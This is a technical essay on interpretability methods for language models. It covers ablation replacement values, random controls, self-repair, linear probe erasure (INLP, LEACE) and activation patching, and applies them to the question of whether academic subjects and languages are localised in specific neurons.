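A neuron multiplies a fixed vector v by its activation z and adds the result to the running vector, so the size of its contribution depends on the length of v as well as on z. A neuron with an activation of 10 and a vector of length 0.01 adds a vector of length 0.1. A neuron with an activation of 1 and a vector of length 2 adds one twenty times as long.

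Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, therefore weight activity by the length of this output vector. They study models that send each token through only a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Their score for a neuron in an expert is

I = ‖v‖ × √(Σₜ (pₜzₜ)²)

where pₜ is the weight that the model gives to the expert at token t, or zero if it does not use that expert. In an ordinary transformer, p would always be 1. When they selected the top 6.25% of neurons by this score, the sets from two samples of the same domain had 58–74% of their neurons in common, compared with 15–24% for different domains.

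Even a large contribution from a neuron may not affect the answer, because another neuron may cancel it or it may point in a direction that later layers don't use. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) reports that in image-recognition networks, ablating units that responded mainly to one class caused little damage, and sometimes none. A unit's selectivity for one class predicted the damage better when combined with its average activity.

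### What to put in place of an activation

Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 5 on every text. It carries almost no information about the input, but setting it to zero still subtracts about 5v from the running vector. The later layers then receive vectors unlike any that occurred during training, and the model may fail for that reason alone.

An ablation deletes information about the input, but the replacement value can also introduce false information. For example, it might make the model treat a question as if it were a different one. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing" and distinguish it from the damage that researchers want to measure. Each common replacement value has its own risks.

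| Replacement | New activation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The neuron may rarely be near zero |
| Mean | Its average over a set of texts | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resampled | Its value on a randomly chosen text | The value may carry information about that text |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input with a different answer | Both inputs may share the information being tested |
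| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Researchers must fit the constant to the test |

Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces the activation with

a* = argminₐ E[ℓ(f(x; a), f(x))]

where f(x) is the intact model's prediction for text x, f(x; a) is its prediction with the activation fixed at a, and ℓ measures the difference between them. The average covers texts from the task being tested. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than a*. If researchers draw the replacement at random, the expected damage is an average of the damage from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

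This extra damage was large in an experiment where GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean replacement and 17.7% as much as resampling.

The choice of replacement value can also affect which domain appears to lose accuracy. Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 on biology texts and 0 on law texts. Setting it to zero changes only the biology activations, so only biology can lose accuracy. Setting it to 8, its mean on biology, leaves biology unchanged but gives every law text a value typical of biology. Researchers who use means should say which texts they averaged over and ideally check whether the pattern holds under another kind of replacement. Li and Subramani's conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation,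 and Han and colleagues found similar results with zero, mean and counterfactual replacement. The large numbers for GPT-2 small therefore don't imply that every result based on zeroing is wrong.

### Choosing the random control

Armstrong and colleagues draw one random set per experiment and subtract its effect from all the results. On 150 mathematics problems from GSM8K, ablating the random set raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%. They attribute the increase to sampling variability, but subtracting it adds 5.3 points to the net loss from every other ablation on that test.

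A single draw is especially risky if a few neurons are critical to the whole model. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that ablating a small group of "keystone neurons" makes a model collapse, while random ablations of comparable size do much less damage. Suppose a model has ten neurons, each of which causes a collapse when ablated. If each random control ablated 2% of the model's neurons, about 18% of the controls (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would include at least one of those ten and collapse the model, while the rest would look fairly harmless.

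Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating the random draw. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses five random seeds, and *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) draws 20 random sets for each set of selected neurons. If the selected neurons were no different from random ones, ablating them would have only a 1 in 21 chance of doing more damage than ablating any of the 20 random sets.

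The controls should also resemble the selected set. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* gives each random set the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, since damage may depend on the layer. For eight of the selected sets, it adds 20 controls that also match how often and how strongly the neurons are active. Without this match, a selected set may do more damage than its controls simply because its neurons are more active, so setting them to zero changes the running vector more.

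### When the damage is not about the domain

Ablating a domain's set of neurons may do more damage than ablating the random control simply because the set includes neurons that the model needs for every text. Armstrong and colleagues therefore exclude the 0.1% of neurons with the highest mean activity across all domains, about 250 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, before they choose any domain set.

Li and Subramani found the same problem when they ablated larger components: attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. For most tasks, ablating the task's own set of components did more damage than the random control. But it reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's set, or 5.4 points with their second selection method. For individual neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and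 14 of them were whole feed-forward blocks. A test on such large components could miss specialised neurons inside them.

The format of a test can also make damage look specific to a domain. If an ablation makes the model answer "A" to every question, its accuracy on four-option questions will fall to about 25%, even if it could still state the correct answers in its own words. If only the biology test is multiple choice, the damage will look specific to biology.

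Zhou and colleagues found that the highest-scoring neurons depended on format. They compared multiple-choice questions with text-generation tasks on the same kind of content. Averaged over their models and set sizes, the sets for the two formats shared 35% of their neurons, while two samples in the same format shared 67% for multiple choice and 61% for generation. If researchers select neurons using multiple-choice biology questions, many of those neurons may therefore have more to do with multiple choice than with biology. Using the same formats for every domain would help to separate the effects of format and domain, as would checking how often the ablated model gives each answer letter.

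Tests with only two possible answers have a similar problem. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* examines models that classify speakers as cognitively impaired or healthy from their speech. Any ablation that makes the model more likely to answer "impaired" will improve its accuracy on impaired speakers and reduce it on healthy ones. The ablated neurons then look specific to healthy speakers, even if removing them only made "impaired" a more likely answer for everyone.

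Differences in baseline accuracy create another false pattern. On four-option questions, a model that starts at 85% in biology can lose 60 points before it reaches chance, but a model that starts at 35% in law can lose only 10. Li and Subramani divide the net loss by the intact model's accuracy:

necessity = (accuracy after random ablation − accuracy after ablating the set) / intact accuracy

This helps, but a drop all the way to chance is still a loss of 71% of the baseline accuracy in biology and 29% in law. We could instead divide by the accuracy above chance, but the result would be noisy for a domain where the model barely beats guessing.

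### Ratios with a denominator near zero

Researchers often summarise a damage matrix by dividing its average diagonal entry by its average off-diagonal entry. In the invented matrix, these averages are 4 and 1.33, so the ratio is 3. The ratio becomes unstable when damage to other domains is close to zero, as we expect it to be if the domains are localised.

Suppose the diagonal average is 2 nats. If the off-diagonal average is 0.01, the ratio of the two is 200. If it is 0.002, the ratio is 1,000, although the difference between 0.01 and 0.002 may be noise. If it is −0.01, because the other sets happened to do slightly less damage than the random control, the ratio is −200, which has no sensible interpretation. The off-diagonal averages in Armstrong and colleagues' language experiments are this small, and two of the three are negative.

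The difference between the two averages is much more stable, at 1.99, 1.998 and 2.01 nats in these three cases. But an average can hide large effects that cancel, such as a loss of 0.5 in one domain and a gain of 0.5 in another, so we still need to look at the individual entries.

### Redundant copies and later compensation

An ablation can also miss knowledge that the model has. For example, if two groups of neurons both store the fact that mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy, and either group is enough for the correct answer, then removing one group won't change the answer. The ablation detects their role only if it removes both. But Qwen2.5-1.5B has about 31 billion possible pairs of neurons, so testing every pair is impractical, and the copies may involve larger groups.

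Attribution patching can also miss both copies. While one copy supplies the answer, a small change in the other barely affects the output, so the gradient for that other copy is close to zero. One of Li and Subramani's methods averages the gradient over several points between the alternative and original inputs. This should help when both copies are only partly active at some of those points.

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation even if they don't hold a copy of the missing information. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention sublayer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how the later layers' contributions to the logit of the model's top answer (its score before the model converts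 scores into probabilities) changed.

After the ablation, a later attention sublayer often contributed more to the answer, and late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A small loss after an ablation therefore does not show that the removed part contributed little in the intact model.

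Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for individual attention heads on ordinary text as well. They define it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

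Part of this repair, possibly 30%, comes from the model's final normalisation step, which divides the running vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains becomes larger. If the divisor before ablation is S and the divisor afterwards is S′, the normalisation step alone gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

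Suppose the original logit is 20, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.11, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost four-fifths of the head's contribution.

These experiments removed attention sublayers or single heads. A domain ablation usually removes feed-forward neurons from many layers at once, which may leave less of the model able to compensate, so the 70% figure doesn't carry over directly. Compensation can mislead us about which parts normally produce an answer, but if the goal is to remove the model's ability to answer, we need to know that the model can still do so.

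### What a null result rules out

A domain's knowledge may be in directions that involve many neurons. Suppose a biology signal is the sum of equal contributions from 10,000 neurons. Ablating 200 of them removes only 2% of the signal, so it may have no visible effect. If the same neurons also carry signals for other domains, an arrangement called superposition, ablating all 10,000 will harm those domains too. Removing the biology direction instead might still affect biology alone, as Saha and colleagues' results in small networks suggest.

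The ablated set may also be too small. Armstrong and colleagues vary its size from 0.5% to 20% of the neurons, which shows whether damage appears only when larger sets are ablated. They also have to ablate random sets of each size, because removing a fifth of the neurons is likely to damage almost any ability.

A larger problem is that different questions in the same domain may rely on different neurons. For each question, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. They then formed a task-wide set from the neurons selected for at least half of the questions. A median of about 4% of a question's selected neurons belonged to this set. Ablating the set still reduced performance on most tasks, so the common neurons mattered, but a fixed set for biology could easily leave out the neurons that store particular facts.

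Finally, the test may not be sensitive enough. If an ablation lowers the probability of the correct option from 0.9 to 0.5 and no other option exceeds 0.4, the model still chooses the correct answer, so its accuracy does not change. But the negative log-likelihood rises from 0.11 to 0.69 nats, which shows the damage.

If ablating 2% of the neurons, chosen by activation share, hurts the model's performance on biology no more than on law, that is evidence that choosing neurons this way can't find a biology set of that size. The model could still have two interchangeable sets of biology neurons, or store its biology knowledge along directions that no set of individual neurons would isolate.

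## Does deleting a probe's direction show that the model uses it?

If a domain's signal lies along a direction that involves many neurons, researchers can delete that direction instead of ablating neurons. A linear probe seems to supply the right one. For two domains, its weights amount to a single vector, which we can scale to length one and call w. The dot product h·w measures how far an activation h extends in that direction, so

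h′ = h − (h·w)w

is the same activation with nothing left along w. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10), then h·w = 11 and h′ = (−1.6, 1.2). The original probe now gives every text the same score.

Researchers delete the probe's direction, w, while the model runs and measure the model's performance. They often take a large drop as evidence that the model uses the label, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that deleting w removed the label from the activations.

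### A label with two copies

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-coordinate example to show why this assumption can fail. Let y be the label, say 1 for biology and −1 for law, and suppose the activation contains it twice, so h = (y, y). If the probe uses only coordinate 1, then w = (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the label perfectly from coordinate 2.

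Deleting coordinate 1 makes performance collapse if the model's later layers use that copy of the label, but has no effect if they use the copy in coordinate 2. Either way, the label is still in the activations, so the result doesn't show whether the model could perform without it.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and an easy label can be partly readable from most directions. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. Randomly chosen single directions distinguished two kinds of reasoning task with 82.5% accuracy on average, and a full probe was always right. The direction that affected the model most when the researchers intervened on it was only 54.0% accurate, close to guessing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*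 (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions, so accuracy alone can't identify the direction that the model uses.

### The refit check

Researchers can check whether a deletion removed the label by training a new probe on the edited activations. Jiang did this with small four-layer networks trained on formal tasks. In one task, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In another, it outputs how many brackets are currently open. The probes predicted these answers from the activations.

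Deleting the probe's direction did not stop a new probe from working. On the bracket task in a transformer, the original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000. On the odd-or-even task in Mamba, a type of network that updates a running memory instead of using attention, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy.

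The effect on the networks' own answers varied much more. On the bracket task, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion. On the odd-or-even task and one other task, the networks lost between 0% and 4.9%. None of these results shows whether a network needed the label, because the deletion had not removed it.

When Jiang deleted random directions that carried about as much variance as the probe's, the networks lost almost nothing. The large losses therefore came from deleting the probe's direction in particular, which is evidence that the network uses whatever lies along w. But w may carry information besides the label, and information about the label also exists elsewhere.

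A performance loss of zero can be even less informative, because deleting the probe's direction w hardly changes the activations if they barely vary along it. In a pretrained Mamba model on the odd-or-even task, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%. Jiang treats such results as impossible to interpret.

The effect of deleting a probe's direction also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, a small transformer, a probe for the number of open brackets was most accurate in the final layer, at 98.8%. The largest drop in performance from deleting the probe's direction, 30.2 points, came four layers earlier. The best layer for reading a label may therefore be the wrong place to test whether the model depends on it.

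### Removing one direction after another

If a refitted probe still works, researchers can delete its direction as well and repeat the process. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call this iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and delete its directions too.
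4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

A probe's nullspace is the set of vectors for which the probe outputs zero. Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection on word vectors grouped by whether the word leaned male or female. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly before the procedure, but its accuracy was 49.3% after 35 rounds.

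In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test whether a model depends on a property. They erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, an older Google model that fills in words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In this experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

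| Property | Directions deleted, out of 768 | Probe accuracy | Share of the most common label | Word accuracy after random deletion | Word accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

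A probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance at that layer. Erasing part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than the random control did. The last row shows the weakness of INLP. The procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions before the probe failed, and deleting that many random directions hurt performance nearly as much.

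As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct label as an extra input after the erasure and retrained the output stage to use it. For part of speech, word accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing the label was enough to explain the damage. The same control would be useful for academic subjects. If a model fails biology questions after erasure but recovers when given the word "biology", the erasure did not remove its biology knowledge.

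The damage was also uneven across classes. In a version of the experiment that hid the words from BERT, erasing part of speech reduced its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Similarly, erasing the subject label could cost a model more accuracy on law than on biology because it relies on the label more in law.

### Jiang's erasure results

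Jiang applied the same test to Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M after further training on the odd-or-even task. The measure of damage was

relative loss = (intact accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (intact accuracy − chance)

so a loss of 1 means that the model is reduced to guessing. INLP cost Pythia 0.71 and Mamba 0.89, averaged over four training runs, while random subspaces of equal size cost 0.024 and 0.013. For a model that starts at 99% on a two-way task, a loss of 0.89 means a fall to about 55%. This is the same Mamba model that had lost 0.02% when Jiang deleted only the probe's direction.

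The results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. The erasure was also incomplete. Across both models and two tasks, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before Jiang's limit of 256 directions, and a new probe for Mamba's odd-or-even label was still right 63.5% of the time. On the bracket task, removing random subspaces reduced Pythia's performance by 0.418, which makes the 0.918 drop from INLP harder to interpret.

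The labels in these experiments were the answers the networks had to give, rather than domains, so we would expect erasing them to hurt performance substantially. A model that answers a question about cell respiration doesn't have to output "biology" and might do just as well without that label. The refit check and the comparison with random subspaces still apply to domains, but the size of the losses does not carry over.

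### Erasure in a single step

INLP removes more from the activations than it needs to. Belrose and colleagues proved in *LEACE* (2023) that a linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average activation differs between classes. Linear erasure therefore only has to make the averages equal.

Deleting a probe's direction usually fails to remove the domain from the activations because that direction differs from the difference between the class averages. Suppose the average activation for biology texts is one unit higher than for law texts on each of two coordinates, so the difference between the averages is d = (1, 1). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently, and coordinate 2 has four times the variance of coordinate 1. A good probe then gives coordinate 1 four times as much weight, so its direction w points along (4, 1). Deleting w changes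 the difference between the averages from (1, 1) to about (−0.18, 0.71), which a new probe can still use to distinguish biology from law.

Deleting d itself would make the averages equal. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) did this with gender in word vectors in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. A single projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the vectors less.

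LEACE goes further and finds the smallest change that makes the averages equal, measured by average squared distance. It first "whitens" the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction. It then deletes the directions that correlate with the label and reverses the whitening. In one formula,

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation, W does the whitening, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

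With two classes, this amounts to estimating the label as a good probe would and then subtracting the estimate along d. In the example, LEACE computes

s = 0.8(h₁ − μ₁) + 0.2(h₂ − μ₂)

and subtracts s from both coordinates. The difference between the averages, (1, 1), gives s = 1, so subtraction leaves (0, 0). Deleting the probe's direction failed because it subtracted along w instead of d.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that LEACE removes at most one whitened direction for a label with two values. In general, it removes at most one fewer direction than there are classes. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT with 18 classes, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common label.

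The two methods also gave different results for where part of speech mattered. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues argue that INLP's effect is hard to attribute to part of speech because the method removes hundreds of dimensions.

The same doubt applies to Jiang's results. The odd-or-even label has only two values, so removing one well-chosen direction per layer should have been enough to erase it, yet INLP removed 140 on average in Pythia and 255 in Mamba. Some of the loss may come from removing other information along those directions. The comparison with random subspaces doesn't fully rule this out, because Jiang matched them by number of directions and not by variance. However, the erasure was incomplete, which would make the measured losses too small. The experiment is worth repeating with LEACE.

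Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer of a model in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had already changed. They measured the model's error in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA-7B, erasing part of speech with LEACE raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method that also makes the averages equal, but changes the activations more, raised the error to 3.24. Both methods erased the same label from the same model, so a large part of the damage can come from the method of erasure.

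### What linear erasure leaves behind

Activations can still carry the information when their averages are equal. In the catalogue example from the first section, each catalogue contained every digit type equally often, so the averages at layer 5 were equal and LEACE would have had nothing to remove. The activations still determined the catalogue completely. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a small neural network could still tell male-leaning from female-leaning words with 85.0% accuracy after INLP had reduced a linear probe's accuracy to chance.

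A transformer's layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use such traces. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than on the intact model. The later layers had made most of the information linearly decodable again. One of Jiang's small Mamba networks still solved the odd-or-even task after a successful erasure, when a new probe scored 51.4%.

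Domains raise a further problem because the label is available from many tokens. If researchers fit an eraser to the last token's activation and apply it only there, attention in the next layer can bring the label back from earlier words in the question, such as "enzyme" and "membrane". To prevent this, they would need to erase the label at every token and in every later layer.

A label can also remain detectable within subgroups after the deletion. Suppose biology texts score one unit higher than law texts on some coordinate when the texts are short, and one unit lower when they are long. With equal numbers of short and long texts in each subject, the subjects' overall averages are the same, but a probe trained only on short texts would separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this problem for gender within a single profession, and adapted INLP by training each probe on one profession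 at a time.

The choice of score can also matter. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that AUROC can stay above 0.5 even when the averages are equal, because it depends on how a probe ranks pairs of examples. Researchers who erase a label should therefore test more than one kind of probe and report any label information that remains.

### Language identity

Human languages are the closest thing to a domain in recent work on erasure. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. To estimate the directions that separate the languages, they used either the average activation for each language or the differences in activations between translations of the same problem. They then deleted these directions from activations on a different set of problems and tested two probes.

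A probe trained before the deletion often failed. With ten directions deleted at a middle layer, its accuracy fell to between 24.3% and 35.7% in three of the models, though it stayed at 94.6% in the fourth. But a probe trained after the deletion was more than 99.7% accurate at every layer and setting tested. Testing only the old probe would have wrongly suggested that most of the information was gone.

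The differences between eleven averages span at most ten directions, so by Belrose and colleagues' theorem, deleting the right ten should prevent any linear probe from identifying the language. The deletion probably failed because the language averages differed along other directions in the new problems. If so, work on academic subjects could have the same problem, since an eraser fitted to one collection of biology questions may not work on another.

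In this test, Punglia and colleagues edited one layer at a time and did not pass the result on to later layers, so the test does not show whether the model uses the remaining information. In a separate experiment, they weakened the language directions while Qwen2.5-7B was solving problems. The best setting raised accuracy from 62.8% to 65.8%. But the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%, and the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

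Giving the model its worked examples in Chinese also raised accuracy, by 3.4 points on nine other languages, and the model then almost never answered in the language of the question. Deleting language directions may therefore have improved accuracy by switching the model to an easier language rather than by removing distracting information. Researchers need to check for this kind of alternative explanation before they attribute a change in task performance after a deletion to the label.

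*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) tested whether a single direction could control the language of a model's output. For each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav took the 150 directions along which activations varied most and chose the one that best separated English from Chinese. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations at layer 18 of 24 turned English output into text with 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random change of the same size. Switching between English and Spanish also worked, so the effect did not depend on a change of script.

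Before any deletion, 89.0% of the output characters were Chinese when the prompts were Chinese. This share did not change when Srivastav deleted the direction in early or middle layers, although adding a push towards English in the middle layers did switch the language. Only deletion at the last layer had a large effect, reducing the share to 17.6% as the model reverted mostly to English.

The model therefore responds to this direction in places where it doesn't need it. Punglia and colleagues' results suggest that this is because the language remains readable from other directions in the middle layers. Srivastav doesn't report refitting the probe, so we can't check this for Qwen 3.5-2B. The model also has to get the language right in every word it produces, whereas an academic subject constrains the output much less, so a subject direction may have weaker effects.

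### Evidence from copied activations

Researchers can also copy an activation from one prompt into another, instead of deleting information, and check whether the computation transfers and produces the expected behaviour. Quirke ranks this highest of four tests. The other three check whether a part of the model is necessary for the task, whether the relevant information can be decoded from it, and whether restoring its normal activation after an ablation repairs the damage.

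The clock-arithmetic heads in Qwen2.5-7B, described in the first section, pass every test but the last. Quirke found that restoring the most important head's activation on the question tokens undid 82% of the ablation damage, while restoring it on the answer tokens undid 6%. But copying that activation from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the addition answer less than the control copy did.

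Quirke found this pattern repeatedly. Across three models, restoring any of eight heads or sets of heads on the question repaired at least 70% of the damage, but none passed the transfer test. In another experiment, Quirke found a direction in Qwen that clearly separated plus from minus in problems such as (a + b) × c. Adding it during the computation never produced the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts each way. This linearly decodable direction did not steer the model, unlike Srivastav's language direction.

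Some part of the models may still carry the operation despite these failures. Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and the test covered only attention heads. A direction already known to carry a task raised success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The failed transfers involved this second, harder situation.

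Successful interventions can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that copying an activation along one direction can change a model's answer through a route that the model does not normally use. They replace the component of activation h_B along a unit vector v with that of h_A:

h_B′ = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

Suppose coordinate 1 is 1 for prompt A and 0 for prompt B, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate 2 is 0 for both prompts, but the model's answer would change if it were larger. With v = (1, 1)/√2, h_A = (1, 0) and h_B = (0, 0), the formula gives h_B′ = (0.5, 0.5). Coordinate 2 is now 0.5, a value it has for neither prompt, and the answer changes.

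Coordinate 1 differs between the prompts and coordinate 2 affects the output, but the two have no connection in the intact model. Because v includes both, it appears to carry the difference between the prompts to the output. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in the hidden layers of feed-forward blocks, both for facts and for a task about names in a sentence. They don't reject the method entirely, because they also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further checks on the names task.

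This also matters for steering experiments such as Srivastav's, which added five times the average gap between English and Chinese activations at layer 18, far beyond the usual range. The random controls show that the direction was special, but they can't show that the model normally chooses its language in the same way.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports examples of information that a probe can read from an image model's activations but that has little effect on the model's output, as well as examples of the reverse. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple pictures. This type of model splits a picture into patches and processes each one as a token, with an extra token that collects information for the answer. They copied single tokens' activations between pictures with different numbers of shapes and compared the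 effects with the accuracy of linear probes for the count.

In the middle layers, copying a shape's token from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, though probes read the count poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were over 90% accurate, but copying them no longer changed the answer. Probes on the extra token were about 90% accurate in the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that attention was still moving information about the count into the extra token.

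A probe's failure at one layer therefore doesn't show that the activation there is irrelevant. The copied tokens may have carried something later layers needed to compute the count, such as partial information about the other shapes. In more complex pictures, copying these tokens often moved the answer in the right direction without producing the correct number.

### Erasing a subject label leaves the knowledge in place

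Suppose researchers use LEACE to erase the subject from a model's activations on questions about biology, law, mathematics and history. They do this at every token and layer, and no new linear probe can recover the subject. With four subjects, this removes at most three directions per layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that leaves at least 1,533 of the 1,536 dimensions, and every weight in the model is unchanged.

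If the model still answers the biology questions, it didn't need the subject label in linear form. It may have recalled what mitochondria do from the word "mitochondria" without using the category "biology". The result would be the same whether its knowledge is in a small group of neurons or spread across the whole model.

If deleting the direction makes the model fail, the model probably used the label or something that correlates with it. For example, it might need the text's subject to work out whether "cell" means part of an organism, a room in a prison or a battery. The facts about cells would still be in the weights, but the model would no longer retrieve the right ones. This could happen whether or not those facts were localised.

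More thorough erasure wouldn't solve the problem. To hide the subject from every possible classifier, linear or not, researchers would also have to erase the word "mitochondria" from the activations, because the word reveals the subject. The model would then fail no matter where its biology knowledge was stored, because the activations would no longer represent what the question was about.

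## What happened when both tests were run on the same domains?

Armstrong and colleagues ran a probe and ablations on the same four groups of academic subjects, then repeated the ablations on English, program code, Spanish and Chinese. They conclude that the subjects can be decoded from the model's activations but have no neurons of their own, whereas the languages and code do have their own neurons. The contrast is large, but some of the paper's figures contradict each other, and its evidence that the subjects aren't localised is weaker than its abstract suggests.

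### The experiment

The three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, have 939,008 neurons in total. The subject groups are quantitative reasoning, biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. Armstrong and colleagues drew 600 questions from MMLU and 450 from the two elementary science datasets. That makes 1,050, but they report a pool of 1,017 and do not explain the difference.

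Each language had 96 passages of 512 tokens, as did code. The English passages came from Wikipedia, the code from a collection of short Python problems, and the Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translated sentences.

For each domain, they ablated the top 2% of neurons by activation share (about 5,000 in Qwen, 4,600 in Llama and 9,200 in Mistral) and subtracted the effect of ablating one random set. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the subjects, and negative log-likelihood per token for the languages and code.

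| Result | Academic subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Above 85% | Not reported |
| Neurons with an activation share above 0.60 | None | 0.65–1.14% |
| Mean net loss on the target domain | 0.121–0.181 in accuracy | 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats |
| Mean net loss on the other domains | 0.031–0.076 in accuracy | −0.012, −0.060 and 0.006 nats |
| Largest overlap between two domain neuron sets (Jaccard index) | 0.0162 | 0.0029 |

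The three values for languages and code are for Qwen, Llama and Mistral, in that order. A rise in loss of one nat per token divides the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens by about 2.72. A rise of 1.82 nats therefore divides it by about 6, and a rise of 3.37 nats divides it by about 29.

The most extreme result was in Mistral, where ablating the Chinese set raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which divides the probability of the correct token by more than 5,000. It raised the loss on English by only 0.013 nats. The criticisms below could not account for a difference that large. A small set of neurons is necessary for Chinese in Mistral, and removing it damages Chinese selectively among the four domains tested.

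The paper's ratios make the other results look more precise than they are. Its abstract cites target losses up to 595 times as large as the losses elsewhere, but that figure comes from Mistral, where the average loss elsewhere was only 0.006 nats. In Llama that average was negative, and the reported ratio of 37 to 1 matches the data only if we ignore the minus sign.

Armstrong and colleagues give less detail about the probe results. They report an accuracy above 85% for the subjects and give 88% in their discussion. They don't describe how they divided the questions into training and test sets, and they report neither a word-count baseline nor a control task. They also write that subjects and languages have "equivalent linear decodability" without giving a probe accuracy for the languages. A probe can very likely tell Chinese from English, so this omission probably doesn't matter much, but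 it means the paper reports both tests only for the subjects.

### The subject damage is not flat

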